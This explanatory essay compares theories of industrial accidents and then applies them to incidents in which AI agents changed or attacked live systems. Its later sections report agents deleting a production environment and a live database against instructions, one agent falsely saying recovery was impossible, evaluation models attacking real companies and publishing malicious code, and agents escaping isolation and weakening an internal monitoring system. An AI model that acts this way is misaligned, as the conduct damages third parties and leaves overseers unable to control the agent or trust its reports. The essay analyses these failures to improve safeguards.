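The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that two properties together make some accidents unavoidable. One is *interactive complexity*, which he describes in a passage quoted in *when accidents are normal*: components affect each other outside the normal production sequence, whether or not anyone designed them to. The other is *tight coupling*, which means the parts have no slack between them, so a disturbance in one quickly reaches the rest. In the Rogers network, which had both properties, deleting a filter on one set of routers disabled another set within minutes.

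Complexity keeps operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling leaves them no time to find out. Small failures, each with its own backup, can then combine in a way nobody planned for. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

Perrow expected little from extra safeguards, since each one adds parts that can interact. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, retell one of his examples. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

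By the same reasoning, an extra approval adds a procedural step but doesn't help anyone foresee an interaction that the designers missed. It may also put the decision in the wrong place. Handling unexpected interactions requires people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires quick responses planned centrally. Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both well. Separating systems is more promising because it reduces both complexity and coupling, and he thought air traffic control had become safer in roughly this way.

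Dulac and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis but think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or use connectors that fit together only the right way. They also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident. Lifeboats, for example, are useful whatever causes a ship to sink.

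Perrow's supporters reasonably reply that companies build complex, tightly coupled plants because such plants are efficient, and will give up only so much output to simplify them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much output companies would give up, and neither side can settle that by theory.

### Whether Perrow's theory can be refuted

Perrow's theory of system accidents is impossible to refute if its supporters are allowed all three of the following replies. If a plant runs for thirty years without a system accident, they can point out that Perrow said such accidents were rare. If an accident turns out to have a simple cause, they can call it a component failure instead. If a supposedly dangerous industry stays safe, they can decide that it was loosely coupled all along.

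To test fairly whether complexity and tight coupling make system accidents more likely, engineers could rate plants for both without seeing the accident records. They could use measures such as the number of shared supplies and the minutes available before damage begins. If the high-rated plants had no more system accidents per year than others with similar hazards, that would be evidence against the theory. Serious accidents are too rare to supply enough data, so researchers would probably have to count small leaks and near-misses.

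The claim that accidents are inevitable is of less use than it sounds. If a plant has a constant chance *p* of an accident each year, its chance of at least one in *t* years is:

chance of an accident = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ

For any *p* above zero, this probability approaches 1 as *t* increases. But if *p* is 1 in 10,000, the probability over forty years is only about 0.4%. People deciding whether to build the plant need to know the rate, which they can't get from the word "inevitable."

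### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations whose safety records seemed better than such theories would predict. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described US Navy aircraft carriers, whose crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck. The Berkeley group also studied air traffic control and electricity grids.

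*Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* reports that even people at the lowest levels on the carriers could make important decisions. Any sailor could abort a landing, for example. The crews also duplicated critical checks. At least three people controlled the setting of the arresting gear, which catches a landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversaw them. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts looked back on three decades of this research and said she thought reliability depended on people's mindset and culture as well as on mechanical control and redundancy.

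Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley researchers, tried to define that mindset. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability* summarises the 1999 paper in which he, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld described "collective mindfulness", a set of habits that people have to keep up from moment to moment. People with these habits take small failures seriously, distrust simple explanations, pay attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do.

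If this is right, a signature from a distant manager adds little, and may do harm if the crew relies on it. Giving everyone the right to stop a job should help much more. A duplicate check is worthwhile as long as the checkers stay alert. Separating equipment gives a crew more time to react, but separating the people makes it harder for them to notice when one job interferes with another.

The most relevant of Dulac and colleagues' objections is that these organisations rarely changed their technology. The Navy had made only a few major changes to its carriers in nearly 75 years, such as the angled flight deck and the steam catapult, and had introduced them slowly. The Berkeley researchers wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Such a crew can spot a departure from normal because it knows what normal looks like, but nobody has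 that knowledge for a while after a modification. The Space Shuttle was closer to that situation, with more than 3,000 waivers that let it fly despite unresolved problems.

The critics also object to how the researchers chose their cases. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Almost any hazardous business still operating would meet that criterion. Comparing accident rates for the same activity would be better, and carrier landings do rather badly on that measure.

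Finally, Dulac and colleagues argue that the Berkeley cases were loosely coupled, so their good record supports Perrow. A peacetime carrier can postpone its flights, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake. This argument does not have to be one of the evasions described above, because anyone could check the spacing and the option to delay without knowing how safe the system was. However, Rochlin and colleagues placed carriers among organisations that are tightly coupled and work under severe time pressure. Both descriptions seem accurate for different parts of the job. The pilot of a landing jet has seconds to react, but the officers on deck can usually keep the next jet waiting.

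The Berkeley group's methods have held up better than its general claims. Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* credits the group with encouraging researchers to observe normal operations, which accident investigators seldom see. Even the group's critics think that other organisations should copy much of the safety culture on aircraft carriers.

### Leveson's STAMP

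Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, describes an accident at an English chemical plant in which no component failed. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after it had added catalyst to the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the cooling water. As specified, it sounded the alarm and held the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

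The plant needed a rule that water must be flowing whenever catalyst enters the reactor, and software that always opened the water valve first. More reliable parts would not have helped. In Leveson's STAMP model (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), such a rule is a *safety constraint*. Accidents happen when people have not identified a necessary constraint or the controls fail to enforce it.

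A controller can be a person, a computer or an organisation, such as a regulator. It needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of how the system works and information about its current state. A change to the system can make the model wrong. Until somebody corrects the model, even a careful operator may take an action that the change has made dangerous. Leveson therefore wants designers to give the maintenance group their hazard analyses and the reasons for safety features, so that the group can use them when it considers changes. She also notes that before the Challenger disaster in 1986, NASA had introduced a new putty and new leak checks for the booster joints without adequately verifying that the joints still met their safety constraints.

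On this account, an approval is useful only if the approver knows the relevant constraint and can find out the plant's state. PG&E's controllers did not know the constraint and could not find out the plant's state when they approved the Milpitas clearance. Redundancy protects against random breakdowns but not against a wrong specification, which every copy will follow. It can also introduce faults. NASA once flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, and every software problem in the flight tests came from the system that managed the redundancy.

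Separating systems leaves fewer interactions to constrain, but the remaining connections still need attention. Air traffic control, for example, is divided into sectors with strict rules for handing over aircraft. Before the Überlingen collision, controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger in the neighbouring airspace but could not get through by telephone.

The main weakness of STAMP is that it fits any accident, because an analyst with hindsight can always name a constraint that somebody should have enforced. Leveson criticises older methods for a similar looseness. In 1995, a crew approaching Cali, Colombia, entered "R" into the flight computer instead of "ROZO", and the aircraft turned toward mountains. She lists seven explanations for that entry, from pilot error to the lack of an international standard, and says that the one an investigator picks may reveal more about the investigator than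 about the crash. STAMP encourages analysts to consider all seven, but they must still decide which constraints matter and how far up the hierarchy to look.

Leveson could reply that STAMP is chiefly an engineering method, and that her stated hypothesis is only that systems theory is a useful way to analyse accidents. If so, the right test is whether engineers who use STAMP before a change find hazards that other methods miss, at a cost they can afford. A good explanation of past accidents is much weaker evidence that the method works.

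### Gradual drift toward danger

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how ordinary work alters a system without any formal change. People have some freedom in how they do any job. They look for ways to save effort, and managers encourage them to save money. Both pressures push the work toward the boundary of safe operation, and people may not notice the boundary until someone crosses it.

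Backup defences make the boundary harder to see. If a plant has several, breaching one has no immediate effect, so the person responsible gets no warning. Whether a shortcut is safe then depends on what people in other departments have done to the remaining defences. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had decided on the ship's extra equipment, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and transfer to the Zeebrugge route, where it needed a different docking procedure, and none of them could see how these decisions combined.

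Diane Vaughan concluded from her study of the Challenger launch decision that drift can also pass through formal review. Engineers repeatedly found damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Each time, they analysed it and judged it acceptable, and each judgement became a precedent for the next. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

In April 1994, American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Scott Snook studied the case and used the term "practical drift" for the way military units had gradually adapted their shared rules to suit their own work. This did little harm while the units operated apart. When their work overlapped, each assumed that the others were still following the original rules. The helicopters, for example, were using a different radio frequency from the fighters.

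Drift theories suggest that a new approval will work at first and then decay, as the people who sign come to rely on each other or on the last decision. Redundancy hides the decay by preventing visible harm. Even separation may not last if people use up the extra room. Rasmussen pointed out that users may offset the benefit of improvements such as radar and anti-lock brakes by changing their behaviour. He thought it more promising to show people where the boundary is and let them practise near it. He also thought safety campaigns work only while managers keep up the pressure.

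People adapt their work everywhere, including in places that never have an accident, and some departures from procedure prevent accidents. Tracing a disaster back to gradual changes in how people worked therefore does not show that similar changes usually end in disaster. The theory also does not fit all of Rasmussen's own examples. He attributed Chernobyl and Flixborough to a systematic migration under cost pressure, but Chernobyl's control rods had been defective from the start, and Flixborough's managers decided on the bypass in a single meeting.

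The theory of drift is easier to test than Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in some systems, because a company can count how often staff skip steps in a procedure each month, before an accident happens. Occidental could have done this for shift handovers on Piper Alpha.

### Wolf Creek and the 737 MAX

At Wolf Creek, water drained through a pipe joining two redundant cooling trains, the kind of interaction Perrow described. But the shift supervisor had foreseen it, and a padlock would have prevented it. High-reliability research explains the quick recovery better than the cause, since three licensed operators had overlooked the conflict. There is only slight evidence of drift, in the test step that staff had marked "not applicable" the day before. But Rasmussen also observed that people write instructions for one task at a time while workers have several in progress, which describes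 the two valve jobs well. STAMP fits best, because the supervisor had stated the right constraint and nothing enforced it.

The 737 MAX is evidence against distrusting redundancy in general, because the repair relied partly on a second sensor. The repair also limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, which loosened the coupling and is consistent with Perrow's theory. High-reliability researchers could point to the engineer who asked about the single sensor but did not get the design changed. Commercial pressure was strong, as drift theories would predict, but managers approved the larger stabiliser movement at one formal meeting rather than gradually. STAMP again explains the most, because the chief project engineer, FAA officials and pilots all had models of MCAS that were out of date or lacked important facts.

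STAMP has an unfair advantage in any comparison made after the event, so its success here is only modest evidence for it. The four accounts agree about approvals more than the disputes between their proponents suggest. Each gives a reason to expect little from adding another approval by someone who shares everyone else's understanding of the system.

### What a second reviewer adds

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how little that signature may be worth. Suppose a change touches 10 interfaces, the points where the altered system meets another one, and there is a problem at each. A reviewer catches each problem with probability 0.95, and missing one makes the others no more or less likely to get through. The chance of catching all ten is:

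0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

So even a reviewer who catches 95% of problems will let at least one through on two such changes out of five.

Now add a second reviewer who is just as good and fully independent. Multiplying their miss rates gives a 0.0025 chance that both miss a given problem. The chance of catching all ten rises to:

(1 − 0.05²)¹⁰ ≈ 97.5%

In practice, the reviewers may both be using a drawing that leaves out a pipe. Suppose that 30% of each reviewer's misses come from a cause they share, and the rest are independent. If *m* is the miss rate and *s* the shared fraction, then:

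chance that both miss a problem ≈ *sm* + ((1 − *s*)*m*)²

With these numbers, that is 0.015 + 0.0012, or about 0.0162. The chance of catching all ten problems is:

(1 − 0.0162)¹⁰ ≈ 85%

The shared cause now accounts for more than nine-tenths of the problems that both reviewers miss. Adding a third reviewer who shares it would raise the result only to about 86%, and adding more would not raise it further, because they would all miss the same problems. With just two reviewers, reducing the shared fraction from 30% to 10% would raise the result to about 93%.

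Dulac and colleagues describe a three-engined Lockheed L-1011 that lost oil pressure in every engine after leaving Miami. Mechanics had installed a new oil plug in each engine and left off the O-rings. Having three engines protected the aircraft against a random failure in one of them, but not against a maintenance error repeated on all three.

The 30% figure is a guess, and the true fraction could be much higher, since the nurses described earlier rarely checked independently. The calculation also treats the ten interfaces as unrelated, although one bad drawing could hide several problems. Reviews that catch every problem would then be more common than calculated, but a review that failed would miss more problems. Either way, a plant with one more day for checking would probably do better to have its second reviewer trace the pipes and cables on site than to send the same drawing to a third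 reviewer.

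## AI agents that change working systems: incidents and measurements

AI agents now edit code, alter settings and delete resources on systems that people are using. In the cases below, an agent took the harmful action itself, unlike in the patching outages of November 2026. The evidence is less complete than what an accident inquiry collects. Most of it comes from the companies that built or ran the agents, which chose what to publish, and some from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously.

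### An agent with an engineer's permissions at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in a service that customers use to track their spending. Two months later, the *Financial Times* reported that the outage had lasted 13 hours and had followed changes by an AI agent. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four unnamed people told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the resources and settings the service ran on.

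Amazon instead blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured *role* (a set of permissions that a person or program can use). It said the outage had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson also confirmed to Reuters that a cost-management feature had failed. Amazon's statement called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that the statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

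The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company. A second incident probably did occur, but Amazon has not explained what it disrupted.

The two accounts of the December outage are easier to reconcile. The *Financial Times* reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineer had not needed the second approval that such changes normally require. Amazon told the newspaper that this engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. If all of this is true, the agent inherited excessive permissions and only one person could have stopped it. Neither the newspaper nor Amazon has explained whether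 that person approved the deletion or had told Kiro to proceed without asking. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that nobody reviewed the deletion.

Amazon argued that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual work. Excessive permissions are dangerous whoever has them, but they only made the deletion possible, and many engineers would have tried something less drastic on a live service. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That means little unless it has counted the changes that agents and engineers made and compared the results.

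After the outage, AWS trained its staff and required peer review for access to live systems. These measures are compatible with the explanation of user error, since a second reviewer catches human mistakes as well as AI ones, although The Decoder saw some tension between the two. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that such access should require peer review whether or not AI is involved, and she is surely right. The damage apparently stayed within one service, so the outage is better evidence about authorisation than about interactions between systems.

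### An instruction without a lock at Replit

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. He was using the agent to develop an application and describing the experience publicly. Although he had told it to make no more changes without his permission, it deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He restored the data despite a message from the agent that this was impossible.

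Lemkin's posts are the main source for this incident, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted live data and called the deletion unacceptable. The company then began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones.

Lemkin gave the right instruction, as did the shift supervisor at Wolf Creek who said that a valve must stay shut, but nothing enforced either instruction. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that "AI guardrails are suggestions rather than hard boundaries". That was true of Lemkin's instruction, but a separate database is a hard boundary as long as the agent has no credentials for the live one.

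The agent's false report about recovery could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. Someone who believed it might have started rebuilding the database by hand and overwritten data that was still recoverable. After a harmful change, people need a way to check the system's state without relying on whoever made the change.

### Evaluations that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, AI laboratories test how well it can break into computers to decide what safeguards it needs. In a common exercise, testers hide a piece of secret text, called a flag, on a machine in a practice network, and the model has to retrieve it. Laboratories remove some of the usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability, so the main protection for everyone outside the practice network is its isolation.

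In the spring of 2026, some tests at Irregular, a contractor for several laboratories, lacked that isolation. Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI attacked real systems during these tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later said all four companies' cases were part of the same issue.

The fullest published account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic explains that its instructions to the model said it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines in the practice environment, which Irregular supplied, did have internet access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about it at the time. OpenAI gave much the same explanation for its own tests with Irregular.

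Irregular acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available". According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, the company blamed human oversight but also argued that fully testing a model's abilities requires internet access. That is reasonable, and it makes a clear agreement about each test more important, because a contractor that runs some tests with internet access and others without it cannot rely on a general understanding that tests are isolated.

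Anthropic says either company could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs as the tests ran, or read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. The simplest check would have been to try opening an outside website from one of the machines. That would have taken a minute, as would the test call to Triple Zero that Optus's engineers did not make.

The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted systems would probably have kept the model off the internet even with the connection open. Irregular had to know about the network to find its mistake, but anyone at Anthropic who read the instructions could have noticed the missing limits.

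### Who was harmed and how the models reacted

Anthropic found three incidents, each with a different model. In the most serious one, Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real website's address. In four runs, the model attacked the real company and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

In another incident, the model published malicious code in a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company that had no connection with the exercise and was routinely scanning new software. Someone listing the organisations that the test might affect would probably not have thought of this company, although it depended on the registry whose contents the test changed.

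In the remaining case, the model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded from the evidence that the target was real, and stopped.

The other two models did worse when there were signs that they had left the simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5, which published the code, noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it had found was simulated. It did not reconsider when strangers' machines began to install the code.

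The false statement in the instructions had removed a safeguard, because a model that has been told it cannot reach anything real can explain whatever it finds as part of the test. Anthropic still doesn't entirely excuse Mythos 5. The model went to great lengths to publish its code, and the company thinks a human participant would probably have realised from the effort this took that it was no longer just a test.

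The model that stopped was also the newest, which Anthropic finds mildly encouraging. It rightly adds that three incidents with different tasks are not a controlled comparison. A much better test would give all three models the same task and the same clues that the target was real, but use a simulated target for safety.

### How the laboratories and their contractor divided responsibility

Constantin argues that the incidents reflect a problem with managing a supplier, because they came from one misconfigured environment. Four laboratories losing control of four models would instead have been evidence about what models can do. Anthropic similarly regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. This explanation of the cause is mostly convincing, because a working barrier would have prevented all the incidents. But one model stopped and another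 continued when given the same open connection, so the models' behaviour affected how much harm followed.

The four companies' cases also should not be counted as independent configuration failures. They resemble the Lockheed L-1011 incident in which one maintenance error left O-rings missing from all three engines and defeated the redundancy. However, each of the four laboratories, as a customer, could have separately checked that the tests were isolated, and apparently none did so in time. Each could easily have assumed that a specialist contractor had taken care of it.

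Anthropic identified three incidents on 24 July, at least twelve weeks after the earliest ones occurred in April. It had started looking only the day before, prompted by OpenAI's announcement that its own agents had broken into another company, and it found suspicious transcripts that same day. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for months, so the delay occurred because Anthropic had not looked, not because the problem was hard to recognise.

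The three attacked organisations could not fill this gap. Anthropic told Irregular and tried to contact all three on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the attacks, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account three days later.

Irregular says it informed the relevant laboratories in late July. Google did not confirm until September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Irregular's post did not give the total number of incidents. A contractor's customers need that number because each sees only its own tests and cannot tell an isolated mistake from a general one.

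In another evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to The Record, the model posed online as invented people, slipped malicious code into a real software project and tried to trick the project's developers with phishing emails. The testers needed to decide which outside people and systems the model could affect, and to enforce that decision. Checking the network configuration would not have helped, because it was already as they intended.

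### What one OpenAI team knew in May

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This attack prompted Anthropic's review. Unlike the models at Irregular, the agents had defeated controls meant to keep them off the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes a communication failure among OpenAI's staff.

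| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage of a shared service that supplies software packages |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
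| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. They were dealing with an overloaded service and a security weakness. The security team blocked a known route to higher permissions, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. This was a sensible repair to one service, but the rebuild also happened to erase the agents' messages, which were the most obvious sign of the larger problem.

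OpenAI seems to have treated an isolation failure as a fault in a shared service, much as Chernobyl's planners treated a reactor test as electrical work. If the team that saw the warning signs in May had helped decide whether to resume testing, somebody might have asked why supposedly separate agents had put so much load on a package service. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the processes that shaped its response.

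More than seven weeks passed between those first observations and the alert on 19 July. The alert was about unusual use of credentials for OpenAI's own service, so the company discovered what its agents had done to Hugging Face while investigating a different problem. By then, Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

The choice of test tasks also contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, ExploitGym. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. OpenAI concluded that the agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. Like the router installation at El Dorado, a task that may be impossible needs a limit on attempts, which the people who assign the task can set in advance.

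OpenAI promised to monitor its agents more, but in October 2026 it disclosed that two agents working on coding tasks had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### Run counts, benchmark scores and surveys

None of these cases shows how often agents cause harm. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced regular reports on models that act against their developers' intentions, with six cases from the previous six months. The cases included agents that shared files with each other without authorisation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said the reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how often they occur. Staff can flag a case, safety teams investigate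 it, and the company then decides whether to publish it. A rise in published cases could therefore mean that agents were behaving worse, that staff were more willing to report them, or that the company had become more open.

Anthropic's review comes closer to giving a rate because it included tests that went well. It covered 141,006 runs in which the model could have obtained internet access, and found unauthorised access to real organisations in six, or about 1 in 23,500. But that rate depends on both how often a test had an open connection and what the model did when it found one. If only 600 of the runs had an open connection, to use an invented number, the rate among those would be 1 in 100. Four of the six runs also used the same scenario, with the fictional company that shared a real one's name, so they are closer to one repeated failure than to four separate ones.

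An agent can cause damage that does not affect its benchmark score. OpenAI's internal version of ExploitGym checked whether an agent had the right flag but not whether it had used the proper method to find it, so an agent could have earned full marks after breaking into an unrelated company. Any benchmark that gives an agent a broken system and checks only whether it fixes the fault would have the same weakness. An agent that restored one service by disabling another would pass. To detect this, the benchmark would also have to measure the second service's health before and after the repair.

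Companies that sell software tools have paid for surveys with more alarming results. Undo, which makes debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of them said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo has an obvious interest in this result, and it chose large companies with complicated, critical software, where outages are especially likely to be noticed.

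Even if the 81% is accurate, it is a poor measure of the risk of a single change. If a company makes 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months, and each independently has a 1 in 600 chance of causing an incident, the company has about an 81% chance of at least one incident. If it makes 100,000 changes, a 1 in 60,000 chance for each gives the same 81%. The survey also covered AI coding tools in general, so it includes code that a person reviewed and installed as well as changes that an agent made to a live system by itself.

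Undo's respondents said that 35% of AI-generated code reached live systems before their engineers fully understood it. The respondents were managers, so this is an estimate of what other people understood. A survey by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool, instead asked developers about their own habits. TechTarget reports that 96% of the survey's 1,100 respondents did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. A developer who checks nine changes out of ten would not count as always checking. Still, the gap between distrust and checking is a reason to doubt that an engineer who supervises an agent will examine every step.

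### More changes and more possible conflicts

If AI tools let a company make more changes at once, its total risk can rise even though each change is no more likely to fail. Twice as many changes at the same failure rate mean about twice as many failures. The opportunities for conflict grow faster still. Among *n* changes in progress at once, the number of pairs is:

pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

When there are many changes, doubling their number roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Most pairs will never affect each other, especially if they belong to unrelated projects. But a reviewer who reads one change at a time can miss two that clash, like the valve jobs at Wolf Creek.

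### Comparing agents with engineers

Companies seldom publish how many changes their agents made without trouble, or how often engineers fail at the same work. Without both figures, readers cannot check Amazon's claim that AI's involvement in its outage was a coincidence, or its critics' claim that an engineer would have done better.

A company could find out by assigning routine changes at random to agents or engineers, with the same permissions and the same review. It would then count the changes that somebody had to reverse and those that harmed another service. If one group's failure rate is *a* and the other's is *b*, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the 5% significance level, is:

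changes needed in each group ≈ 7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*b* − *a*)²

The company would need about 2,300 changes in each group to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, and about 23,500 to tell 0.1% from 0.2%. Large cloud companies probably make that many routine changes fairly quickly, so the comparison is practical for small, reversible failures.

Random assignment matters because agents and engineers otherwise get different kinds of work. Agents will look safer than they are if engineers keep the difficult jobs, and more dangerous if engineers use them only when stuck. The count should also include changes that went wrong without causing an outage, such as an attempt to delete a live database that access controls blocked, because frequent attempts show a problem with the agent even if none has succeeded.

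## Which change controls carry over to AI agents

Suppose a security scan at a hospital flags a firewall rule labelled "patient records" as too broad. The rule lets ward devices reach a group of servers. An engineer asks an agent to tighten it, and the agent works out which connections the records system needs and blocks the rest. But the original rule also allowed traffic for nurse-call alarms, nightly backups and the monitoring that tells IT staff whether equipment is working. A patient could now press the call button without alerting anyone, and the monitoring that might have revealed the fault has stopped too.

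The hospital in this invented example already has change controls, but its managers designed them for engineers who make a few changes a day. An agent can make dozens an hour and may interpret an instruction more broadly than its author intended. The reviewer of its changes may be another copy of the same model.

### Screening by effect

Under 10 CFR 50.59, nuclear engineers consider whether a change affects a function the plant relies on, rather than going by a label such as "security hardening", which makes the job sound as if it can only reduce risk. That principle carries over well to AI agents, but the hospital has to screen each step as well as the task, because the hospital's engineer assigns the task but the agent chooses the steps.

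*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with agencies from four other countries, recommends that organisations classify agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They could easily leave tightening a firewall off such a list, because it sounds like a precaution.

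For a firewall, a simple program can work out the effect without relying on the label:

connections at risk = connections in use that the old rule allows and the new rule blocks

Any connection on this list should trigger a full review. In the hospital, the list would include the nurse-call alarms, so screening would stop the job before anyone knew what the traffic was for.

Screening also determines whether reviewers can keep up. Suppose a proper review takes ten minutes and the agent proposes 60 changes an hour. A reviewer who has to look at all of them must either spend only one minute on each or fall 54 behind every hour. If screening sends her only one in 20, she has three to review, which takes half an hour. The other 57 go ahead without review, so she should spend some of the remaining time checking a random sample of them.

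### A record of dependencies

Agents may be better than people at finding what a change will affect. An engineer rarely has time to read every configuration file and months of traffic records before editing one rule, but an agent can do it every time. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), the software engineer Boris Tane proposes that an agent examine every code change before it goes live. The agent would list how the change could cause harm and test each possibility against current traffic and the system's actual configuration.

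This would find most dependencies that leave a trace. An agent that looked only at one afternoon's traffic would miss the backups, which run at 2 a.m. It would see the nurse-call traffic only as an address and a port number, which don't show that patients rely on it. The supplier may have the documentation that explains it.

Somebody therefore has to maintain a record of each service's owner and purpose. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help run online services, recommends that such a record also mark missing observations. Otherwise, an agent could mistake a gap in the data for proof that nothing depends on the rule. If the record named the clinical engineers as owners of the nurse-call system, the hospital would probably catch the problem before the change, as long as the agent or a program had to ask them.

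### A shared register of work in progress

Agents often work at the same time in the same place. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a collection of 33,596 code changes that agents proposed, 79.4% of which were open at the same time as another agent's.

To measure how often such work clashes, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave agents pairs of programming requests. In some pairs, both requests required incompatible edits to the same code, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. In the others, two pieces of new code had to work together. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how often the combined code satisfied both requests:

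| Arrangement | Conflicting edits | Code that must work together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent given both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, free to send messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, told to agree each change | 22% | 71% |

Three other models showed the same drop when agents worked at the same time. In 58% of the failures on conflicting edits, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed both sets of tests. The valve jobs at Wolf Creek failed in a similar way. Messages between agents helped little because the agents read them late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then each left the merging to the other.

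A register therefore has to hold one job until the other finishes, because telling agents about each other is not enough. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that each job declare what it will touch before work starts, and that overlapping jobs never run together. Agents work in seconds, so a later warning often arrives after the conflicting code has been written. Mediratta and colleagues object that taking turns becomes impossible with hundreds of agents. That is true if every agent must wait for every other, but jobs that touch nothing in common can still run at the same time.

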